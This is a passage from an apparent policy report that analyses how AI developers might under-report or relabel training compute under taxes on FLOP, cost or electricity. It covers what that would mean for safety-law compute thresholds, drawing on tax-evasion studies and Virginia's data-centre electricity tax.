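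Sandmo notes that the basic model treats discovery as equivalent to conviction, although a court may reject the tax office's assessment. With a compute tax, discovery would often not lead to conviction. If a tax office adopted the European Commission's margin, which lets a developer understate its total by up to 23%, it could not punish a 15% shortfall that an auditor found. The chance of a penalty would be close to zero for shortfalls up to about 23% and would rise after that, so a cynical firm would report near the bottom of the range it could defend.

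### Why a tax tempts more firms than a threshold

A compute threshold gives a firm a reason to misreport only if its true total is above the threshold. Misreporting saves the firm the cost of the safety duties, and this saving is the same however much compute it has to hide. A developer at 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP has to hide about 5% to escape a 10^26 rule, while one at 5 × 10^26 has to hide over 80%, which is much harder. Hiding more than necessary brings no further gain. The incentive to misreport is therefore strongest just above the threshold and falls quickly as the true total rises.

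Under a tax on FLOP, a firm saves money on every FLOP it hides, so developers at 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP both have a reason to under-report. *Position* (2026), which argues for token taxes, treats misreporting as a problem that enforcement has to solve, since a lab would earn more by declaring fewer tokens.

Most of these false reports would not change how safety law treats a model. If a firm reports 70% of the true total, a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP appears as 3.5 × 10^25, and both figures are under the Californian and New York threshold. A model of 10^27 appears as 7 × 10^26, and both figures are over it. But the regulator would miss models just above the threshold, including those whose developers only wanted a lower tax bill.

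If every firm reports 70% of its true compute, a model appears below 10^26 FLOP whenever its true total is under 10^26 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP. If models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step has the same length, about 15% of those between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP would fall outside the rule, because log10(1.43) = 0.155. The share would be 5% if firms reported 90% of their compute, 11% if they reported at the bottom of the Commission's margin, and 30% if they reported half.

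Assuming an even spread probably understates how many models would drop out, since smaller models tend to outnumber larger ones. If the number of models above a given size halved each time the size doubled, 30% of the models above the threshold would drop out.

Under-reporting would only delay when a frontier developer crosses the threshold on paper. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer that reported 70% of its compute would cross about three months late. A developer that under-reported by the same share, trained one model of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and then stopped growing would never cross on paper.

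A regulator that knew about the 30% under-reporting could lower its threshold to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. California might be able to do this, since Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says the state's Department of Technology may recommend updates to definitions, including the definition of a frontier model. But a lower threshold would also cover an honest developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and developers who under-reported by more than 30% would still escape it.

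All of this applies only where the tax figure and the safety figure are the same or have to agree.

### The money at stake in one large run

Consider a training run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that each achieve 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million, and a 10% tax on that cost would be $14 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment, the run uses 97 million kilowatt-hours, and Virginia's tax on data-centre power would be about $1.1 million. A firm that hid 30% of the run would save $4.2 million under the 10% tax and about $330,000, roughly a thirteenth as much, under the power tax.

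The $2 figure is now out of date. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that surveys cloud companies and their customers, reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October completed rentals were at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53.

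| H100 price per hour | Cost of the run | 10% tax | Tax saved by hiding 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $118 million | $11.8 million | $3.5 million |
| $2.00 (the example above) | $139 million | $13.9 million | $4.2 million |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $163 million | $16.3 million | $4.9 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $190 million | $19.0 million | $5.7 million |
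| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $245 million | $24.5 million | $7.4 million |

A buyer of 69 million chip-hours would not pay the advertised price, so the last row is an upper limit. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips, so prices may also fall again. A developer would now probably use newer chips, which would do the same 10^26 run for less money.

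The table also shows that a tax on cost could be twice as high in one year as in another for the same run, while a tax on FLOP would not change. Under a tax on cost, a firm could also lower its bill by understating the price it paid per hour. That would be just as illegal as under-reporting FLOP, but the reported FLOP total would still be correct.

Under a broad tax, a firm could save more by under-reporting than the figures for a single run suggest. The blogger Calero estimates that the final training run uses about 10% of a developer's research compute, based mainly on one estimate for one lab in one year. If that is right, a developer with a 10^26 run spends about $1.4 billion on research compute at $2 an hour. A 10% tax on all of it would be $139 million, and hiding 30% of that compute would save $42 million.

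### Safety duties and fines compared with the tax

Whether the tax or the threshold gives a firm more reason to under-report depends partly on what the safety duties cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act costs up to 17% of an AI system's total expense, and another that it costs up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither estimate is about frontier models, but for the $139 million run, 17% would be $24 million, more than the whole 10% tax, while €400,000 would be about a tenth of what the firm saves in tax by hiding 30% of the run.

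Some duties are clearly cheap. The transparency report that California requires of every frontier developer covers such things as the developer's website, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm ZwillGen. Much of that would appear on a product page anyway. Economists working on California's privacy rules estimated that the first year's risk assessment would take each firm 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or about $6,800, according to AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*. Assessing catastrophic risk from a frontier model surely costs much more, but even a hundred times as much would be under $700,000.

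The safety frameworks of large developers and the EU's testing and security duties are more expensive. Delay may cost a developer more than any of these if it has to finish its tests before it can sell the model. But a large developer that already has one model above 10^26 FLOP remains covered in California and New York whatever it reports about the next, so it would save little by hiding the next one from the safety regulator. A FLOP tax would add millions of dollars to that saving.

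Fines for breaking the safety laws could offset that incentive if a false tax figure also counted as a breach. Suppose the tax office charges the unpaid tax plus 20%, and the safety regulator adds its maximum fine. The table gives the chance of detection above which a risk-neutral firm would lose money on average by hiding 30%. The EU row assumes a firm with a turnover of €20 billion and an exchange rate of one dollar to the euro.

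| Safety fine added to the tax penalty | Hiding $4.2 million (tax on one run) | Hiding $42 million (tax on all research compute) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 83% |
| California, or a first violation in New York: $1 million | 69% | 82% |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | 52% | 79% |
| EU: €600 million | 0.7% | 6% |

Once the hidden tax is large, the American fines barely deter under-reporting, because they are fixed sums whose maximum is smaller than the saving on even a single run. The European maximum is so large that a small chance of paying it would be enough to deter a firm. But the Commission would rarely impose the maximum, and it could act only if it received the false figure.

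### Exemptions and quotas

If a tax exempts some kinds of compute, a firm can also owe less by reporting the correct total but mislabeling part of it as exempt. Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a tax that would create an incentive to do this, because the tax aims to slow research without slowing the use of existing models.

Calero would set a hard cap on the research compute each company may use in a year. Below the cap, a progressive tax would start at a level high enough to spare small firms, and its rate would rise as the company approached the cap. Calero would also cap individual training runs separately, as a backstop. Companies with approved safety cases could have a higher research cap. Calero would measure research compute in FLOP across all activities, including failed runs, because spending or chip-hours would be easier to game.

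Under a progressive tax, a firm saves the most per unit by relabeling its last units of research, because they are taxed at the highest rate. Suppose the first 5 × 10^26 FLOP of research are untaxed, the next 3 × 10^26 are taxed at 10%, and anything above that is taxed at 30%. If compute costs $139 million per 10^26 FLOP, a company with 10^27 FLOP of research owes $125 million. Reporting a fifth of that research as inference cuts its bill by $83 million, or two-thirds.

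To address this problem, Calero suggests subtracting a company's inference compute from all the compute it owns and comparing the remainder with the research compute it declares. But a company that labels research as inference passes this check, because both figures fall by the same amount. Calero acknowledges this and presents the cap on single runs as a partial remedy, since a large training run is harder to pass off as something else.

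That is true of a classic pre-training run, but less so of newer methods. In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts is inference, and for AlphaGo Zero it used nearly all of the compute. Generating synthetic data is also inference. Calero's general rule is that compute counts as research if the company controls it and the outputs benefit its research in some way. The rule would cover both cases, but to apply it, an auditor would have to find out where the outputs went.

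Calero also proposes a tax on deployment that rises with a model's capability, to slow job losses. This would reduce the reward for relabelling, because a company would gain only the difference between the two rates. If the rates were equal, it would gain nothing, but the taxes would no longer discourage research more than deployment.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests quotas instead of a tax. Frontier companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Labels matter even more under these quotas than under a tax, because a company that wrongly labels 5% of its compute as customer inference or safety research doubles what it can use to develop new capabilities. In a race with competitors, the extra research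 could be worth far more to the company than the rental price of the chips.

The proposal is meant to remove the reward for labelling capabilities research as safety research, rather than rely on a regulator to check the labels. Most research will probably mix the two, and a regulator would find it very hard to tell them apart. So companies would, with limited exceptions, have to publish all the code and results from the safety quota. A company that used this compute for capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, a company might keep its best algorithms out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a quota of about 5% and raising it later.

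The inference quota is harder to protect in this way. An outside customer could use the model to generate training data and send it back to the developer. That compute would be genuine external inference, but it would also serve research. To prevent this, the group proposes forbidding companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customer data.

For safety thresholds, the direction of the relabelling matters as much as its size. If research is taxed and inference is exempt, declared training compute falls. Taxing inference and exempting research, as Korinek and Lockwood favour, would raise it. Although the stated purpose of both Calero's tax and the AI Futures quotas is safety, both encourage firms to under-declare training compute, which is the more dangerous error for a safety regulator.

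### Reasons to report high

Firms can also have reasons to report more compute than they used, partly because of existing tax law. The US research credit covers rent for computers used in qualified research, though not the purchase of chips. Under its simplified method, the credit is 14% of research spending above half of the average for the previous three years. An extra dollar claimed for compute therefore raises this year's credit by 14 cents and lowers the next three years' credits by 7 cents in total. A 10% compute tax on that dollar would outweigh the credit over the four years, but not in the first year.

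Deductions have a similar effect. Compute is a business cost, and a profitable firm that overstates its costs by a dollar saves 21 cents of federal profits tax, more than the 10 cents it would pay under a 10% compute tax. Both incentives are weak for the leading AI developers while they make losses, because they have little profits tax to reduce. They are stronger for profitable cloud and technology companies that also train models.

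These incentives mostly affect the dollar amounts a firm reports, while thresholds are set in FLOP. A firm can inflate a cost by overstating the price per chip-hour without changing its FLOP figure. If it instead labels customer inference as research to claim the credit, its declared research compute rises, but the total for any one model may not. The incentive to overstate would therefore do little to correct an understated training run, unless the tax office compared the compute behind a firm's research credit with the compute on its compute-tax return. The firm would then have to choose between a larger credit and a lower compute tax, or risk an obvious contradiction.

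A developer that is raising money usually wants to look large to investors, and it would take a legal risk if it reported fewer chips to the tax office than to them. But developers mostly tell investors about dollars, chips and gigawatts, and seldom about the FLOP used to train a particular model. Some developers also benefit from looking frugal, as DeepSeek did when it reported direct costs of less than $6 million for V3.

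## How do firms report quantities once they are taxed?

Economists have measured how declarations respond to taxes on income, imports, fuel and cars. This requires an independent source for the true quantity, because people who under-report also hide the evidence.

### False reports and real cuts

If a government taxed FLOP, the declared total would probably fall. Part of that fall could be real, because some developers would train smaller models or cancel runs that were no longer profitable. The rest would come from false or relabelled reports. The government loses the same revenue either way, but the difference matters a great deal to a safety regulator. Suppose two developers each planned a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold in California and New York, and both declare 9 × 10^25 once the tax applies. One trained a smaller model, which the safety law has no reason to cover. The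 other went ahead as planned, so the law covers its model, but the regulator overlooks it because the two declarations look the same.

Harju, Kosonen and Slemrod (2017) detected misreported mileage on used cars imported into Finland. The importer declares the mileage, and a higher mileage means less tax. An inspector later records the mileage again. Since mileage only goes up, a lower figure at the inspection means that the importer overstated it. They often found such "missing miles".

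In the same study, imports of used cars fell after the tax rate rose, but only among importers who did not cheat. If developers responded in the same way, a tax on FLOP would reduce training only among honest developers, whose reports the regulator could already trust. The others would train as much as before and report fewer FLOP.

Mileage is more like FLOP than income is, because it is a physical quantity that a machine counts. But Finland's required vehicle inspections provide a second mileage reading, while no government routinely takes a second reading of a developer's chips.

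### What other people report

Most of the evidence on third-party reporting concerns income. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment with the Danish tax agency on a random sample of about 42,800 individual taxpayers. In 2007 the agency audited half of them without warning and checked every item on their returns. It did not audit the other half, even if something looked suspicious.

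The auditors found under-reporting of only about 1.8% of net income. The rate was 0.3% for income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported to the agency, and 37% (41.6% in a later draft) for income that only the taxpayer reported. These high rates may overstate evasion, because they compare it with a net figure in which gains and losses nearly cancel. For positive items alone, the rate was 15.8%. But auditors rarely find income that leaves no trace, so true evasion was probably higher.

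Third parties reported about 95% of all income, which is why the overall evasion rate was so low. The other 5% accounted for 87% of the evasion the auditors found.

The agency compares each return with the third-party reports, so it will almost certainly notice a missing wage, even if it audits few people. Self-employed Danes, who had income with and without third-party reports, under-reported 11.6% of the income that only they reported, but just 0.9% of the income that someone else also reported. Third-party reporting was not assigned at random, and Kleven and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between types of income could explain part of the gap.

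The following year, the agency sent letters to some of the employees in the sample, telling them either that it would audit their next return or that it would audit half of their group. Employees who received a letter were more likely to correct their income upwards, and the letters promising a certain audit had the larger effect. This is encouraging for a compute tax, since a tax office could credibly make the same promise to the few large developers. But the Danish auditors had bank statements and invoices to check, and an auditor of training compute might have only the developer's own logs.

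*Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), shows a similar pattern. In these projections, taxpayers misreport 1% of income when a third party both reports it and withholds tax from it, as employers do with wages. They misreport 6% when a third party reports the income without withholding tax, and 55% when there is little or no third-party reporting.

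The table shows what these rates would mean for a 10^26 threshold if developers declared their compute as accurately as Americans declare each type of income. Like the earlier example, it assumes models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Outside record | Share misreported | True compute of a model declared at 10^26 FLOP | Models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP that would appear below the threshold |
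|---|---|---|---|
| Report and withholding | 1% | 1.01 × 10^26 | 0.4% |
| Report only | 6% | 1.06 × 10^26 | 3% |
| Little or none | 55% | 2.2 × 10^26 | 35% |

The first row would apply to a cloud company that charged its customers the tax and paid it to the government. The second would apply to an electricity utility or cloud company that only reported what a developer used. The third applies to a developer that trains on its own chips and declares its own FLOP. The 55% is a poor forecast for such a company, though, because it comes largely from sole owners of small businesses, such as plumbers and gig workers, who may have no accountant or colleagues to notice a false return.

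The 55% is also an average of very different taxpayers. *Tax Gap* (2024), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), analysed IRS audits of people with this kind of business. It found that 28% reported their business income correctly, 65% under-reported it by an average of about $13,500, and 7.5% over-reported it by about $3,500. If developers varied as much, a safety regulator could not correct for misreporting by multiplying every figure by the same factor or lowering the threshold by the average error.

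The IRS figures are limited because they rest on audits of tax returns for 2014 to 2016, and the 2022 projections assume that people's behaviour has not changed since. Johnson, who used to run the IRS research programme behind these figures, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update the IRS planned for autumn 2025 is still delayed.

Auditors also miss a lot of under-reporting. The IRS compares auditors with one another, estimates what the best of them would have found in every audit, and adds the difference. GAO reports that this adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost to individual under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For people who run their own businesses, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion. The IRS has not investigated why auditors miss so much, and its officials do not know whether the adjustment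 is too large or too small.

### Shifting to what nobody checks

An outside report protects only the number it covers. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) used Ecuador's corporate tax returns to show that firms that had to correct one number changed another to make up for it.

Ecuador taxes company profits, which are revenue minus costs. To deduct its purchases, a firm has to list them by supplier on its value-added tax return. The tax authority could estimate the minimum that each firm must have sold by adding up what its customers listed and using records from credit card companies, customs and banks. Firms had declared less than this in 24% of filings. In 2011 and 2012 the authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct earlier returns.

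Only 10% to 20% of firms filed a corrected return after the tax authority sent notices about discrepancies in their declared revenue, partly because some notices never arrived and partly because legal obstacles made it hard to prosecute firms that ignored them. Firms that filed one raised their declared revenue by 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy when the notice gave the authority's figure, and 36% of them matched the figure exactly. But they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue, so their taxable profits hardly changed.

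The notice that Carrillo and colleagues reproduce compares a declared revenue of $190,500 with the $255,300 that the tax authority calculated. A firm that accepted the correction would report $64,800 more revenue. If it then raised its reported costs by the average amount, they would increase by about $62,200, and its taxable profit would rise by only about $2,600.

These were all changes in reporting, because the notices concerned years that were already over and no firm could respond by selling less or buying more. Carrillo and colleagues think the data are hard to explain by honest mistakes, such as firms forgetting both sales and costs the first time. More than half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000, and 28% of the firms had initially declared no revenue. The cost firms increased most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is difficult to verify.

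For compute, the outside record would probably be a cloud company's bill. Suppose the bill shows that a developer rented 69 million chip-hours on H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The developer cannot credibly dispute the hours, but it could report the run as 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP by declaring a utilisation of 30%, or by declaring 40% and attributing a quarter of the hours to inference.

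Firms whose notices did not state the size of the discrepancy raised their reported revenue by only 36 cents per dollar of it, so they were apparently still under-reporting. A safety regulator that asked a developer for its chip-hours before revealing the cloud company's figure would at least learn whether the developer's reports were reliable. If the regulator revealed the figure first, the developer could match it, and the agreement would prove little.

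Carrillo and colleagues also found that in 26% of filings, firms declared lower costs than their suppliers had reported, even though declaring costs reduces the tax. They attribute this to the tax authority choosing whom to audit by profit rate, which is profit as a share of revenue. A firm that hides some of its revenue and the costs behind it seems smaller but normally profitable. Ratios would be an equally weak check on compute. A regulator that looked for unusual FLOP per kilowatt-hour would catch a developer that understated only its FLOP, but not one that understated both its FLOP and its energy use.

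The firms in the study had a median declared revenue of about $41,000, and a frontier developer that ignored a formal request from the Commission, as they ignored the tax authority's, would risk a large fine. The shift to unchecked numbers is more likely to carry over to frontier developers, because it does not depend on a weak tax authority. Carrillo and colleagues expect it in richer countries too, wherever the authority can check only part of a return, and they cite earlier research consistent with this.

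This kind of misreporting can also mislead people who use the figures for purposes other than tax. Martinez (2025), in *Tax Evasion and Productivity*, points out that economists estimate firms' productivity from accounts in which some firms inflate their costs to save tax, which may bias the estimates. A safety regulator that used tax figures for compute would face the same problem, since the firm would have chosen those figures with the tax authority in mind.

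### Higher tax rates

Data on Chinese imports suggest that higher tax rates lead to more evasion, although under the standard model they should not make evasion more profitable if the fine is proportional to the unpaid tax. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003) compares what Hong Kong reported exporting to China with what China reported importing from Hong Kong, product by product. Hong Kong exporters had no Chinese tariff to avoid, so their figures served as the independent record. For each additional percentage point of tax on a product, the gap between the two figures was about 3% larger.

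Fisman and Wei measure the gap as a difference in logarithms, so a tax ten percentage points higher would go with a ratio of exports to declared imports about 35% higher (e^0.3 ≈ 1.35). Importers would then declare about 26% less than at the lower rate, which happens to be close to the 30% under-reporting in the earlier examples.

That calculation probably overstates the effect of a 10% compute tax. In an earlier version of the paper, Fisman and Wei (2001) found that evasion responds more strongly at high tax levels. NBER's summary of their work, *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2002), reports that evasion rose sharply once the rate passed the median of 34%, so much that raising a tax could reduce revenue. A compute tax of a few per cent would be far below that rate, but one meant to make developers train less, such as a tax with a top rate of 30%, would be much closer to it.

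The Danish experiment by Kleven and colleagues points to a smaller effect. People facing higher tax rates evaded somewhat more, but this response was small compared with legal avoidance. Rates may matter less where records are good, since a Danish employee had few ways to hide a wage at any tax rate, while a Chinese importer could hide part of a shipment or declare it as a different product. If so, a high tax on data-centre electricity, which utilities meter, would cause less under-reporting than an equally high tax on FLOP.

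Some importers in the Chinese data also appear to have relabelled goods as similar products with lower taxes. More of a highly taxed product went missing when the tax on a closely related product was low. The pattern was clearer when Fisman and Wei measured quantities instead of values. An importer who understates the price of a shipment still declares the right number of items, but one who declares them as a different product removes them from the original product's count. Labelling training as inference would distort a FLOP total in the same way.

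China's customs service in the late 1990s is only loosely comparable to a modern tax office, and traders could hide goods from it entirely. The research design is therefore more useful here than the 3% figure. If a chip's seller and its owner each reported it to the tax authority, the two lists could be compared in the same way, though they would count chips rather than FLOP.

### Exempt uses

A tax on each FLOP or chip-hour would be an excise, a tax on units of a particular product. The IRS states in its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) that it has no reliable way to estimate the under-reporting of excise taxes. One of the best measurements of this under-reporting comes from diesel.

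US governments tax diesel burned on public roads, but not diesel used for other purposes, such as heating. The fuel is essentially the same, so a truck owner could evade the tax by driving on untaxed diesel. In October 1993, federal rules began requiring suppliers to dye untaxed diesel red, so inspectors could detect it just by looking at the fuel in a truck's tank.

Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, found that sales of taxed diesel rose by 26% after regulators required untaxed fuel to be dyed, while sales of untaxed heating oil fell by a similar amount. Truckers had no reason to drive a quarter more that month, and homeowners had no reason to heat less, so most of the change must have been fuel that people had previously bought untaxed and burned on the road.

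The dye also made other untaxed fuels more attractive to evaders. Marion and Muehlegger found that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, which suppliers did not have to dye, rose after the new rule. They interpret this rise and changes in how sales responded to taxes and prices as evidence that evaders found new methods.

Their figures also help to separate false reports from real cuts. Before the dye, a 10% increase in the tax rate raised revenue by 6%. It would have raised revenue by 8.5% without evasion, and by 10% if nobody had responded to the tax. Evasion therefore accounted for 2.5 of the four lost percentage points, and lawful responses, such as driving less, for the other 1.5. If FLOP responded like diesel, more than half of any fall in declared compute would be false, and a regulator could not treat the fall as a slowdown in training.

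Those proportions come from a market with very many small buyers and a product that anyone could divert. A frontier developer has fewer ways to divert compute, and a tax office can watch the developer more closely. The reason the dye worked carries over better. It physically marked the exempt product until someone used it. Compute has no such mark. A chip performs the same multiplications in training as in answering a customer's question, and nothing about the chip afterwards shows which it did. A signed statement from the hardware, known as an attestation, could in principle provide a mark, if the hardware could tell the two kinds of work apart.

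It also matters which firm the government collects the tax from. In standard economic theory, the same people ultimately bear a tax whether it is collected from the seller or the buyer. Muehlegger (2015), in *Does Evasion Break the Law of Tax Incidence*, used state diesel taxes to show that this does not hold when some firms in the supply chain can evade more easily than others. A compute tax could be collected from the chip maker, the cloud company or the developer. A cloud company already bills each customer for chip-hours, so it would have to falsify its sales records to hide a run. But a developer that owned its data centre would be both seller and buyer, so the government would have no separate firm to collect from.

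### Staying below a monitoring threshold

The closest parallel to a safety threshold is in Spain, where the tax agency has a special unit for firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more staff per firm than the rest of the agency and checks firms more closely. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez studied it in *Under the Radar* (2018).

Many more firms were just below €6 million than the overall distribution of firm sizes would suggest. Economists call this excess "bunching". To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at each size, leaving out sizes near the threshold, and extend the curve across the gap. If the curve predicts 400 firms in a narrow band below the threshold and there are 520, the extra 120 have probably adjusted something to stay in the band.

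The bunching was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. This is consistent with the Danish results, in which records made people report honestly, because extra inspectors are a threat only if they have records to check. A firm that sells to other companies on invoice has more to lose from closer inspection than one that sells to the public for cash, so it tries harder to avoid the unit.

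For compute thresholds, this implies that better records would make false reports harder but also give developers more reason to stay below the threshold. A developer with well-documented chip-hours could still stay below 10^26 FLOP by actually training a smaller model, which the law permits and a regulator may even welcome. If records were poor, the regulator could do little with its extra authority, so developers would have less reason to avoid reporting compute above the threshold. A lack of bunching would therefore not prove that a threshold was working.

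Bunching alone does not show whether firms are reporting falsely or staying small. A Spanish firm can stay below a threshold by leaving out some invoices or by turning down a December order. Kleven and colleagues separated these responses in Denmark, where many people report incomes at the exact point where a higher tax rate begins. They compared the number of people at that point before the audits and after the auditors had corrected the returns. Most of the bunching remained, so it was mostly legal avoidance. An authority could do the same for compute by auditing every run reported between, say, 7 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If most of the totals remained below 10^26 after the audit, developers would be training smaller models, but if many rose above it, they would be reporting falsely.

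The threshold in Spain differs from those for AI. Spanish firms fear that closer attention will uncover tax they already owe, while a developer that crosses a compute threshold mainly faces the cost of safety duties. If compute were taxed and the tax office and safety regulator shared their files, a developer would have both reasons to stay below the threshold. Spain also has enough firms near €6 million for a clear excess to appear just below the threshold, whereas a regulator might see only a few models close to 10^26 FLOP in a year. Three models at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP could reflect bunching or chance, and the regulator would have to audit them to find out.

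### A few large firms with a thin paper trail

The taxpayers in these studies were mostly individuals, small firms and traders. A handful of closely watched AI developers, with many employees who could expose a false return, would probably cheat less than the rates in this section suggest.

Evidence about large companies is weak, however. According to its methodology, the IRS bases its estimate of under-reporting by companies with assets of $10 million or more on audits from 2005 to 2011. It takes the examiners' proposed corrections at face value, although courts and appeals often reduce them for large corporations, which would make the estimate too high. It also makes no allowance for what examiners missed, which would make the estimate too low. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the low share of unpaid US tax that the IRS attributes to corporate under-reporting, about 6%, doesn't prove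 that large companies report honestly.

Complexity may also make large taxpayers harder to audit. GAO describes a pilot in which two teams of IRS examiners, one specialising in very wealthy taxpayers and the other performing the IRS's usual research audits, reviewed the same tax returns from individuals with incomes above $30 million. The teams generally identified different problems, so either alone would have missed some. Similarly, an experienced tax auditor could verify a developer's cloud bills but miss an implausible utilisation rate that an engineer would question at once. The IRS has also said that it takes time to develop the expertise to find evasion in new areas, such as digital assets. A compute tax's figures would probably be least reliable in its first few years.

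FLOP also leave less of a paper trail than sales do. Ecuador could estimate a firm's sales because the firm's customers had to list their purchases to deduct them. When a developer trains a model on its own chips, there is no customer or invoice. If it rents the chips, the cloud company records the hours but not necessarily the number of operations. Utilisation is usually between 20% and 60%, so the same honest bill is consistent with FLOP totals that differ by up to a factor of three.

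## Can meters and auditors be trusted when money depends on the reading?

An electricity bill is an even less direct measure of FLOP than a cloud company's bill, but the supplier owns the meter and loses money if it reads too low. Virginia has taxed data centres on meter readings since July 2026, and its levy is the closest thing to a compute tax that any American state has collected.

### How Virginia measures the power

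Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators owe $0.011 for every kilowatt-hour that a data centre consumes between 1 July 2026 and 30 June 2028. When the power comes from the grid, the operator doesn't have to declare anything, because the supplier lists the tax on a separate line of the bill, collects it and passes it to the State Corporation Commission (SCC), which regulates the state's utilities.

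Operators that generate their own power must send the SCC a monthly return with the tax and report their usage every quarter to the Department of Environmental Quality, which must verify it with the SCC. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) describes this as a new compliance obligation for sites outside normal utility billing. Both declarations come from the operator, so they could match and still be wrong. Generator permits would be a better check, since a 50-megawatt generator cannot produce more than 36 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days. Records of fuel deliveries could narrow the range further.

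People have already disagreed about self-generated power at a large AI site. In 2025 the mayor of Memphis, Tennessee, said that 15 of the 35 gas turbines at the data centre of the AI developer xAI were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, then published thermal images showing 33 of the 35 giving off heat. No tax depended on the number, and the images could not show how much electricity each turbine produced.

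### Who counts as a data centre

A supplier can add the tax only if it knows that a customer is a data centre. Virginia's definition covers facilities whose main service is storing and processing data and whose equipment handles at least one megawatt of power and cooling. It excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access. A site that draws one megawatt all year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours and owes about $96,000 before any refund. The one-megawatt floor therefore creates only a small jump in tax, and it hardly matters for frontier training, because a site that size would take about 11 years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run under the chip assumptions used earlier.

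Utilities have a good reason to measure electricity correctly, because they earn several times as much from each kilowatt-hour as the state collects in tax. They have less reason to classify customers correctly. If a utility bills a data centre as a warehouse, it still gets paid for the power, and only the state loses revenue.

The tax law does not create a register of operators, although the SCC may issue further rules. But most large operators have already identified themselves to claim Virginia's sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment. To qualify, an operator generally has to invest at least $150 million, create 50 well-paid jobs and sign a memorandum of understanding with the state's economic development authority. The exemption saves operators an estimated $1.9 billion a year, according to News From The States. That is about three times the maximum that the electricity tax can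 raise, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers*. A large operator would therefore lose far more by giving up the exemption than it would save in electricity tax by passing as a warehouse.

The exemption also produces a second set of figures, which operators have no reason to understate. Wingfield reports that they declared $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software purchases in the 2025 fiscal year. An official with both sets of figures could ask why a firm that had bought billions of dollars of servers was paying tax on so little electricity. However, the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, notes that the estimate of the exemption's value is self-reported, and nobody has independently verified it.

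The Virginia General Assembly also requires the SCC to report each year, from October 2026, how much power data centres have contracted for, how much water they use and what generators they have permits for. Legislators get only totals, so they could tell that the industry had underpaid but not which firm was responsible. The SCC collects the underlying figures and could compare them with individual accounts.

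Tax records may also fail to show a safety regulator how much electricity an AI developer uses. If several parties own, run or occupy a data centre, the one responsible for the electricity account owes the tax. In a rented building that may be the landlord, with the AI developer as one of several tenants, and the state's record would then show only the building's total. The landlord will probably want to pass on the tax, though, and will need a fair way to divide it, such as a submeter (a separate meter) for each tenant. A tenant wants its submeter to read low and the landlord wants to recover the whole bill, so a reading that both accept is better evidence than a figure from either alone.

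### How the cap shifts the cost to rivals

The state keeps at most $600 million a year from the tax. It puts anything above that, minus administrative costs, into a fund and refunds it the next year to operators in proportion to the tax they paid. At $0.011 per kilowatt-hour, the cap is reached at

$600 million ÷ $0.011 = 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, or 54.5 terawatt-hours (TWh),

which is an average load of about 6,200 megawatts. Virginia's data centres used approximately 5,050 megawatts in 2024, according to the forecasts of peak load that News From The States cites. At that level all year, they would owe about $490 million, so the cap applies only if the industry has grown by about a quarter since then.

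Above the cap, under-reporting no longer costs the state anything. Suppose data centres use 60 TWh and one firm accounts for 6 TWh. If everybody reports correctly, the state collects $660 million and refunds $60 million, and the firm's net bill is $60 million. If the firm hides half of its use, the state collects $627 million and refunds $27 million. Leaving aside administrative costs, the state keeps $600 million in both cases.

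| | Everyone reports correctly | One firm hides 3 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps | $600 million | $600 million |
| The firm pays, after refund | $60 million | $31.6 million |
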